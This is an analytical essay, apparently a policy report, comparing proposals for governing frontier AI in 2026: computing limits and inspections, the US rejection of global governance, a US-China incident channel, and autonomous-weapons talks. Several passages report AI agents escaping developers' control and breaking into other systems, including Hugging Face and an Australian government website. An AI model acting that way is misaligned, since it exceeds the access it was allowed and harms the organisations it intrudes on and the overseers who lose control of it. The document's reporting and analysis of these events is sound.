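There is no agreed measure of dangerous capability, and the Panel had already found weaknesses in the companies' own tests. A government could dispute any finding that its leading company had crossed a capability threshold, and the council would have no settled way to resolve the dispute.

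Supporters of computing limits point out that operations are much easier to count than abilities, and that developers can estimate them before training begins. But the limits go out of date as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 1.25 × 10²³ in two years. After four and a half years, it would fall below the limit, and a developer could train it without oversight.

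Scher and colleagues answer this by proposing that the agency could lower the limits as methods improve, and that states would ban research that makes training much more efficient. The ban is the weakest part of the design. Inspectors can count chips, but to enforce the ban they would have to monitor what scientists think about and publish, which would be difficult because a useful idea can be short enough to send in an email.

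The computing limits would also restrict AI development from the first day. Google's PaLM model used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2022, four years before the Call, so a limit of 10²⁴ is below what leading developers had already reached. That suits a treaty meant to stop the race. Governments that want AI to keep improving under supervision, as the signatories of the Call do, would need a much higher limit and would have to rely more on capability tests, which nobody has agreed on.

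### Secrets

Inspectors who can see how a company trains its models could learn trade secrets worth billions of dollars, and a hostile state might place its own spies among them. Limiting what inspectors see would partly address these risks. An agency that needs to know only how many operations a data centre performed may not need access to the model, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets states cover sensitive equipment during some inspections. Such limits help much less with capability tests, because evaluators have to work with the model.

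Military secrets are a harder problem. Exempting military data centres would give every state an obvious place to hide forbidden work. Without an exemption, the United States and China would have to let foreigners monitor some of their most sensitive computers.

The comparison with the IAEA is misleading on this point. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept safeguards only voluntarily and keep their weapons programmes outside them. An AI agency would instead have to concentrate on the two most powerful states. The IAEA's history shows that most governments will accept inspectors, but it offers little evidence of whether the strongest ones would.

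### Starting without Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would be the agency's most important members, but neither signed the Call at launch. Two days later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting dialogue on AI drift towards global governance. China, by contrast, supports a larger role for the UN.

Stubb replies that guardrails serve both powers' interests and that a growing list of signatories could create momentum. The first point is persuasive, since neither government wants the other's AI agents loose in its networks. The two have also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, but they did so directly, which suggests that they can address a shared danger without giving an agency authority over either.

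The other signatories have some leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and could ask buyers to accept monitoring. Using this leverage against the United States, its main military ally, would be harder than signing a statement. Scher and colleagues do not expect a coalition to succeed without the two leading powers, and concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

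Some critics think governments should not wait for a new agency. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. Governments could enforce those laws and negotiate an agency at the same time. Enforcement would also reach the American companies that the Call's signatories cannot inspect, if Washington were willing to act against them.

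## The case for national control and limited dialogue

At a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios set out the American alternative to the Call. Under it, each government would regulate AI at home, and governments would meet only to share what they had learned.

### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

France held the Council's rotating presidency that month and called the meeting. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the reason was the summer's incidents, in which developers had lost control of models that then broke into other companies' systems, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026). The Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Panel; Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both asked for common safety standards; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's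 agents had hacked.

The Council had already held formal meetings on AI under the British presidency in July 2023 and the American presidency in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and South Korea held another in September 2025. But the Center on International Cooperation describes the 2026 meeting as the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Because the Council deals with international peace and security, France had to explain why the subject belonged there. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise useful for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons.

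Other members pressed for common rules. Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said the international community had to regulate AI as it had the atom, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said in the FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the country would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted a global system of governance based on consensus as soon as possible, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). He also accused unnamed major powers of pursuing "digital hegemony".

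### What Kratsios argued

Kratsios said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to News' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026). "Superintelligence" here is President Trump's new name for AI, whereas the UN's Advisory Body used the word for far more capable systems.

His main argument was that people should be governed by representatives who answer to them. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, and he urged other governments to do the same for their own people. The political scientist Robert Dahl made a scholarly version of this argument in 1999. Dahl doubted that international organisations could be democratic, because citizens already have little influence over their own country's foreign policy and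 lose more when their government bargains with others. Voters could not remove the council of a world AI agency the way Americans can vote out members of Congress who pass an AI law they dislike.

Kratsios also argued that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI development or "constrain it with new global governance structures". If one country writes a bad rule, others can see the damage and avoid copying it, but a bad global rule would do damage everywhere and leave no country to compare with. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives some support to this worry, since its limit on training is below what Google had already reached in 2022. The Call is much milder. Testing and incident reports would take developers time and money but would not cap what they can build.

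His third point was that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". It has drifted somewhat, since the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must seek "common understandings" among governments. But no such text can bind the United States, which can decline to sign a treaty and veto a Council decision. Other governments might copy UN recommendations into their own laws, which would affect American companies that sell there. Those would still be national laws, though, and Kratsios had just told other governments to pass their own.

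He did leave room for cooperation, saying that bodies like the Council should share "best practices to build domestic capacity", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He listed US domestic efforts, including work with leading developers on testing and new clearinghouses that coordinate fixes for software flaws, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

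The argument about voters is persuasive only where voters can get rules if they want them. Trump has said that the United States does not need new AI-specific regulations, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, even though state legislators are closer to voters than Congress is. In China and Russia, national control gives the public little say over the technology or the regulator. National control can still be the better choice for a democracy, but the case for it then depends on how well that democracy regulates.

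### Expertise, capture and speed

"You cannot govern technology you do not understand," Kratsios told the Council. The UN has no laboratory that tests frontier models. Britain has an AI Security Institute that tests models and works with the United States and leading developers, but most national governments, like the UN, lack this expertise. The UN's lack of expertise is a good reason not to hand oversight to its current staff, but a weaker reason to oppose a new agency, which could hire specialists, as the IAEA had to do after it opened in 1957.

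American officials also fear that governments that abuse a technology will gain influence over the body that oversees it. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission warned of "authoritarian regimes seeking to impose their vision of controlled surveillance societies", according to the Associated Press.

There is evidence for this fear. In August 2022 the UN's human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs, which included intensive surveillance, might amount to crimes against humanity. In early October the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the report. The United States was a member and voted for the debate. In a vote that close, two more allies could have changed the result, and a state that leaves the body also gives up its own vote.

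The other common complaint is that the UN is slow. The Stimson Center's *AI on the agenda* observes that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams. Nearly three years passed between the creation of the Advisory Body in October 2023 and the Panel's first report in July 2026. Legislators can also be slow, and the European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. National agencies that already have legal powers can move faster, so Kratsios's list of testing and law enforcement measures answers the complaint about speed better than his appeal to Congress does.

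### Leaving the UN's bodies

The Trump administration has acted on the same distrust by withdrawing from international bodies. These are the ones that matter most for technology:

| Body | Decision to leave | Link to technology | Reasons the administration gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | January 2025, effective January 2026 | Pathogens and health technology | Its handling of COVID-19, failure to reform, political influence and unfair dues |
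| Human Rights Council | February 2025 | Surveillance and digital rights | It shields governments that abuse human rights |
| UNESCO | July 2025, effective 31 December 2026 | AI ethics and neurotechnology | Divisive social causes, a "globalist" agenda and the admission of Palestine |
| IPCC and the UN climate convention | January 2026 | The IPCC was a model for the AI Panel | Membership is contrary to American interests |

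The January 2026 decision covered 66 organisations, 31 of them in the UN system. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them wasteful, badly run or captured by interests opposed to those of the United States. Five weeks later, the United States opposed the AI Panel's appointment and urged the UN to return to its "core missions" of peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

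Fear of authoritarian influence does not explain the whole list, which also included the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of mostly democratic governments that opposes repression on the internet. The ITU, ICAO and the IAEA were not on it. American officials said in January that they wanted to concentrate on standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, such as the ITU. Washington has therefore kept its seat in bodies whose technical rules affect American industry. It might also join an AI standards body if staying out would let China write the standards.

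### Russia's version

Russia also wants governments to control AI nationally, but it supports a role for the UN. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, told the Security Council that human control is the main way to reduce the risks and that each state decides what form that control takes. States could, for example, limit where and for how long a system operates, or ensure people can switch it off. He said dialogue should be between states and proceed by consensus, according to РАПСИ's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Consensus would let Russia block any text it disliked, and limiting the dialogue to states would exclude the companies and campaign groups that attended the Geneva Dialogue.

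Repkin did not want the Council to lead on AI, because he thinks Western states have too many of its seats and Africa, Asia and Latin America too few. He preferred specialised forums, and cited a Geneva group of government experts on autonomous weapons. Earlier that month the group had agreed by consensus on a report that included a working definition of such weapons. By late November states had postponed UN talks on regulating AI weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

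On 24 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, adopted a Russian draft resolution that supports the Panel and the Dialogue and affirms the UN's central role in global discussion of AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, China and India voted for it. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states taking part supported the text, although Russia asks for dialogue by consensus. Russia's delegation accused Western opponents of trying to delay important decisions, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

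Russia can support this UN role without giving up any control over its systems, because the draft leaves out military AI and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can compel a state to do anything. Russia and the United States have sometimes voted together on resolutions that touch on weapons. In December 2025 both opposed a plan for informal talks on military AI, which the Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

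France and Britain, which asked for common AI rules in 2026, have also guarded their independence on weapons. In December 2025 they joined Russia and the United States in voting against a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, although Britain, France and the United States had already made their own promises to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons.

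### When the harm starts abroad

On the day of the Council meeting, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Australians had no vote on how the United States regulates OpenAI. Bengio told the Council that none of its members could contain such a threat alone.

A regulator that answers only to its own voters has little reason to count damage elsewhere. Suppose a risky way of testing AI agents is worth $10 million to the developer's country and is likely to cause $4 million of damage there and $12 million abroad. The home regulator would see a gain of $6 million and allow the tests, although the world would lose $6 million. Sharing best practices would not solve this, because the regulator may understand the risk and still have no reason to prevent it.

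Supporters of national control answer that states can defend themselves. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had been attacked by AI and had used AI to defend itself. Governments can also strengthen their networks, prosecute intruders and deal directly with one another, as the United States and China did in their narrow deal on AI incidents. These measures are useful, but most begin after an agent has escaped. Hugging Face's defence also depended on a Chinese model, which Delangue said had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones, so a company relying only on American AI might have coped less well.

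### Governments with no power over developers

A large market gives a government power over foreign companies. The European Union can require American developers to follow its AI Act because they want to sell there. A small country that makes the same demand may lose access to the product, and it cannot stop its citizens from downloading an open-weight model.

Money and expertise do not guarantee that a government can see what AI companies are doing. Miliband wants governments to have that access, but he described it as an "offer" from the companies, which both sides should now carry through. If Britain depends on the companies' cooperation, a government without a testing institute is in a much weaker position.

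At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios told countries that depend on foreign AI that no country can be self-sufficient in the technology, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He said "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's own people, and that the United States wants to help. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, made a similar offer in June, promoting partnerships among free-market economies as an alternative to global governance, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

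This could give poorer countries better AI sooner than a UN programme would. But it gives them no say over how developers test the models, and their access depends on decisions in Washington. In New Delhi, Kratsios noted that Trump had repealed export rules that put India in a second tier of countries. The previous administration wrote those rules, and a later one could restore them without consulting India.

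## The case for starting with small groups

The United States rejects any global authority over AI, but it has dealt directly with China. On 25 September 2026, two days after Kratsios spoke to the Security Council, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Supporters of starting small think cooperation should begin this way, with the few states able to build frontier AI first agreeing on whatever they can and later opening the arrangement to others.

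### Why fewer parties might do better

In 2009 the journalist Moisés Naím argued for "minilateralism," in which governments bring together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem. For frontier AI, those countries might be the United States and China.

The simplest reason to start with a small group is that fewer governments can block a text. If each government independently had a 1% chance of blocking it, seven governments would reach consensus 93% of the time, and 193 would do so 14% of the time. The real gap is smaller because governments negotiate in blocs. The number of parties also matters less if the two most important ones are rivals, since two rivals can deadlock more easily than seven friendly governments.

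Governments that host leading developers also have more to teach each other, since most governments have no practices for testing advanced models before release. Before the leaders' November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

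Supporters add that states at the frontier lose less by sharing information with a small group. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a virus is partly a guide to making one, so sharing it with two governments is safer than sharing it with 193. But this argument fails for training methods. China could use an American company's secrets far better than Uruguay could, so the United States has more to lose by telling its closest rival. A small group is therefore a good place to discuss dangers, but not how the best models work.

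### How two rivals drafted a treaty for everyone

The main precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously backed an Irish proposal for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States proposed a draft in August 1965, and the Soviet Union proposed a competing one in September. They disagreed mainly about NATO, because Moscow wanted to rule out any arrangement that gave West Germany a share in controlling nuclear weapons. In late 1966 the two sides agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control of them, to anyone. The wording allowed American bombs to stay in Europe under American control.

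On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union tabled separate but identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. The committee had five members from each alliance and eight non-aligned states, including India, Mexico and Sweden, though France left its seat empty. The drafts left the article on inspection blank because the two powers had not agreed how the IAEA would work with Euratom, the joint nuclear inspectorate that several Western European countries already had.

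Non-nuclear states then spent ten months changing the text. Mexico pressed to move the promise of disarmament from the preamble into a binding article, and Sweden later strengthened its wording. Italy and other states objected to a treaty without an end date.

| Subject | Drafts of August 1967 | Treaty of July 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear disarmament | An intention in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith (Article VI) |
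| Peaceful nuclear technology | A right to take part in exchanging information | Also a duty on states able to help others to do so (Article IV) |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | An intention in the preamble to share the benefits | An article on sharing the benefits (Article V) |
| Inspection | Blank | IAEA safeguards, which states can accept singly or as a group (Article III) |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, after which the parties would decide on an extension (Article X) |

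Non-nuclear states did not get everything they asked for in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its disarmament article has no deadline, and the treaty contains no promise by the nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. The Security Council offered a weaker assurance in a separate resolution.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it opened for signature on 1 July. It took effect in March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. China and France joined only in 1992. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

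This history shows that bitter rivals can write a text together and that almost every other state may then accept it, but it is weaker evidence for leaving those other states out at the start. The two powers drafted the treaty, but the General Assembly, a body of all UN member states, began the process and finished it. In November 1965, before the two powers had agreed on anything, the Assembly set out principles for the treaty, including "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Eight non-aligned governments also took part in the talks where the two powers presented their drafts.

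### Where the precedent fits AI badly

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricted states that had not drafted it, whereas an AI agreement between the United States and China would have to restrict their own companies. If the two countries copied the treaty's bargain instead, they would keep frontier AI for themselves and ask everyone else to do without it. Few governments would accept that, because they want the technology for their hospitals and schools.

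The drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also already had an inspectorate, the decade-old IAEA, and their governments controlled their own bombs. Private companies build frontier AI, and no international body has experience inspecting them.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 may be a better model for a first step. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain concluded it in Moscow in under two weeks and then opened it to all states. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Governments could likewise start with AI incidents that spread across borders, because the victims may notice them without inspecting data centres.

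### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The September deal resembles that kind of first step. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but did not go on to hold regular talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a new dialogue began in September 2026 during trade negotiations in the United States. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at their Washington summit to continue it in November and to open the incident channel. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, and that the Chinese statement had few details.

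The incident channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks a hotline could help but says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no attack was under way. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. A model theft, an intrusion and a market crash would call for different officials.

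Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" stands for superintelligence). In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI in general terms, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Because only one side has described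 the promise in public and nobody can check it, it gives the two armed forces little reason to trust each other.

Officials were also due to hold the next round of the dialogue on 27 November, a date both sides had confirmed, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether that round took place and, if so, what it settled. The details of the channel may have to wait until the leaders next meet, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

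The dialogue is also vulnerable to the trade dispute, because the two governments run it through their trade negotiations. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce expires in January. If the trade talks broke down, the AI talks could stop too, when both governments might most need the incident channel.

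Neither government seems ready for much more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump says the two countries could build safeguards together, but he also says "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

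Chinese specialists have proposed limits and safety measures on which the two sides might agree. Several specialists opposed slowing AI development at a forum in Hong Kong, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had urged more caution on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, wanted limits only on systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, favoured safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. They do not speak for the government, but Singapore's prime minister has suggested a similar reporting scheme to the signatories of the Call.

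### Other small groups

Several other groups already work on AI, and they differ in who can join and what they can check.

| Group | Members | How others join | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel and dialogue | 2 | No known procedure | Nothing, though each side can question the other |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | 10 at its launch in 2024 | By agreement with the members | Models that are public or that developers choose to share |
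| G7 | 7 countries, with the EU taking part | By invitation | Nothing directly; companies report on themselves |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | By agreement of the members | Nothing on AI |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories at its launch in 2026 | China has invited other states | No known power to inspect |

The network of institutes has the most technical skill. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its members have tested models together to find out why different laboratories get different results from the same system. In the first test they used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so they didn't need permission. They have no right to examine a model that a company keeps private, although some institutes have voluntary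 agreements with developers.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". China is not a member and has its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Joint tests by the network and the association would be a modest step towards an agreed measure of dangerous capability, and would not require any government to accept inspectors.

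The G7 has already tried opening a small group's work to others. It published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, and in May 2024 Japan launched a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions that support the effort. Members of the group can endorse and discuss the code, but the G7 had already written it. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has published companies' reports on how they follow the code, but it does not verify them.

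Apart from the bilateral channel, the G20 is the only one of these groups that brings the American and Chinese governments together. In 2019 its members adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's, so a text written largely by Western governments gained the support of China and Russia within weeks. The principles are broad and non-binding, which helps explain the speed. A host can also disrupt the membership. In November 2025 Trump said that South Africa, a full member, would not be invited to the Miami summit.

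China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it in Shanghai a year later. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that its 29 signatories are mostly low- and middle-income countries and that it concentrates on technology transfer and development. Apart from China, few of these countries could build a frontier model. Supporters of the UN might like this small group because it is built around states that other groups left out. But it does little to support the argument that the leading powers should agree first, because the United States is absent. It also makes later expansion harder. If the G7 and China each gather followers around a different text, opening both to all states would still leave two systems to reconcile.

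### The states left outside

States outside a small group would bear the risks of AI without a say in the rules. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website, but Australia is not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing, and nothing announced so far obliges either government to warn a third country.

A two-party deal may also leave out much of the harm. Suppose again that risky tests of AI agents are worth $10 million to the United States but cause $4 million of damage there and $12 million abroad. If $7 million of the foreign damage fell on China, the two governments together would count $11 million in losses and have a reason to stop the tests. If only $5 million fell on China, they would count $9 million and let the tests go ahead, although the total damage worldwide would be $16 million. As more parties join, more of the damage is counted.

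Supporters of small groups reply that excluded states would be safer with a working agreement between two powers than with a universal one that is never concluded. This is true of some dangers. If the United States and China stopped their companies from releasing models that could help someone start a pandemic, people in Kenya would benefit even if Kenya signed nothing. The Partial Test Ban Treaty likewise reduced radioactive fallout for countries that had no part in the Moscow talks.

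The reply is weaker on the promise to open the arrangement later. Non-nuclear states won changes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 because its purpose was to stop them from building bombs, so it needed their signatures. The United States and China would not need Kenya's signature to regulate their own companies, so Kenya would have less bargaining power. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have more bargaining power because the chip industry depends on them.

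Excluded states would therefore do better to ask for terms at the start than to count on winning them later. They could ask the two powers to publish the agreement, warn any country affected by an incident, and set a date and conditions for others to join. The General Assembly could adopt these terms as principles before the two powers finish their text, as it set out principles for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1965.

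## Can all states agree on rules in time?

States outside a small group can insist on terms only if the bodies where they do have a vote can agree on a text. Supporters of universal-membership bodies think wide participation makes agreement possible, because governments more readily accept rules they helped write. Critics think it makes agreement harder, because each additional government brings its own objections, which weaken and delay the text while the technology advances.

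The voting rule may matter as much as the number of states, which is what both sides focus on. In autumn 2026, governments considered nearly the same question about autonomous weapons twice within a month, once under majority voting and once under consensus.

### One question under two voting rules

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Not all of these weapons use AI. A drone whose pilot chooses the target and decides to fire is not an autonomous weapon. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that this is harder with weapons whose effects are difficult to predict.

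On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution about these weapons. The resolution called on the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Three weeks later those parties met in Geneva for their Review Conference, which they hold about every five years. It ended early on 21 November.

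| | First Committee | CCW Review Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part in the decision | 193 UN members | 128 parties to the convention |
| Rule | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Positions | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | Around 100 states wanted binding rules; the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan |
| Result | A call for negotiations, which binds nobody | Two more years of work by experts, with no promise of a treaty |

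According to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), the five states that voted against the resolution were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The source for the positions in Geneva is Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

The comparison is imperfect because an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines as well as a treaty, so some of the 163 states may not want binding rules. At least 35 of the 163 also had no say in Geneva, since the convention has only 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count made halfway through the conference. If all 98 were parties, they would make up about three-quarters of the membership, enough to win under almost any rule except consensus.

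### Twelve years of talks

The CCW is a framework to which states add protocols, or supplementary treaties, on particular weapons. Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The CCW's parties held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014, and a formal group of government experts began work in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

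Forty countries had called for new law by the previous Review Conference, in December 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to stop the conference from opening negotiations. A US proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct won little support. The parties settled for ten days of talks in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

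In 2023 governments gave the experts until 2026 to draft the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The experts' consensus report of September 2026 set out elements for possible regulation, along with the working definition of autonomous weapons. Consensus deserves credit for this, even from its critics, because Russia and the United States accepted the report. But agreement took twelve years and did not settle whether the rules would bind governments, the question on which they disagreed most.

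The Review Conference then had to decide what to do with these elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Egypt wanted a fixed deadline, and Norway asked for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions that would lead to voluntary guidelines.

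The two sides disagreed over which verb to use. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", and the parties replaced it with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used "elaborate", which was already in the 2021 mandate. The experts now have until 2028 to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

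Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible, though Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes further than the one from 2021 because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just consider measures. But any protocol would need consensus, so the United States and Russia can still block it and have gained two years.

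If AI kept to the pace in the UN Panel's report, by the end of the experts' two years it could complete software tasks 11 to 64 times longer than at the start. The estimate doesn't cover weapons, but the software that picks out targets is likely to improve too. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained after the conference that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

### Why the objectors object

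The American position has changed with the administration. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. Its delegation said the 2025 text could lead towards "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Kratsios made the same argument about civilian AI to the Security Council in September 2026. A later administration could reverse the vote again, so a failed negotiation in one year does not prove that a treaty is impossible.

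Russia has objected mainly to where states discuss autonomous weapons. Its delegate told the First Committee that a resolution on these weapons had "an unacceptable goal" (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024). Russia wants the subject to stay with the experts in Geneva, where it has a veto that it lacks in the General Assembly.

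Consensus also stopped the Review Conference from doing its ordinary work of reviewing how states were carrying out the convention's existing rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons. Nakamitsu was disappointed that procedural disagreements prevented this review while conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing, Anews reported. Governments may have good reasons to refuse new duties, but they had already accepted the duties under review. When a body also needs consensus on its procedure, a state can avoid scrutiny without having to defend its record.

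States have sometimes reached agreement under the consensus rule. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had widely adopted them. The United States had dropped its opposition a few weeks earlier. Consensus worked because no major power wanted the weapon badly enough to block the ban. But several major powers are already investing heavily in autonomous weapons, and the convention has not added a protocol since 2003.

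### Getting around a veto

States that want a treaty can negotiate it outside the forum. After the CCW's parties agreed to only modest limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, and they signed one fourteen months later. Governments did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties are open to every state, but China, Russia and the United States have joined neither.

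The landmine ban still influenced some states that did not join it. The United States largely stopped using the mines, but it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia, which never accepted the ban. Finland, whose president helped to launch the Call, left in January 2026. A majority of states can write a strict rule quickly, but they may abandon it if a dangerous neighbour does not follow it.

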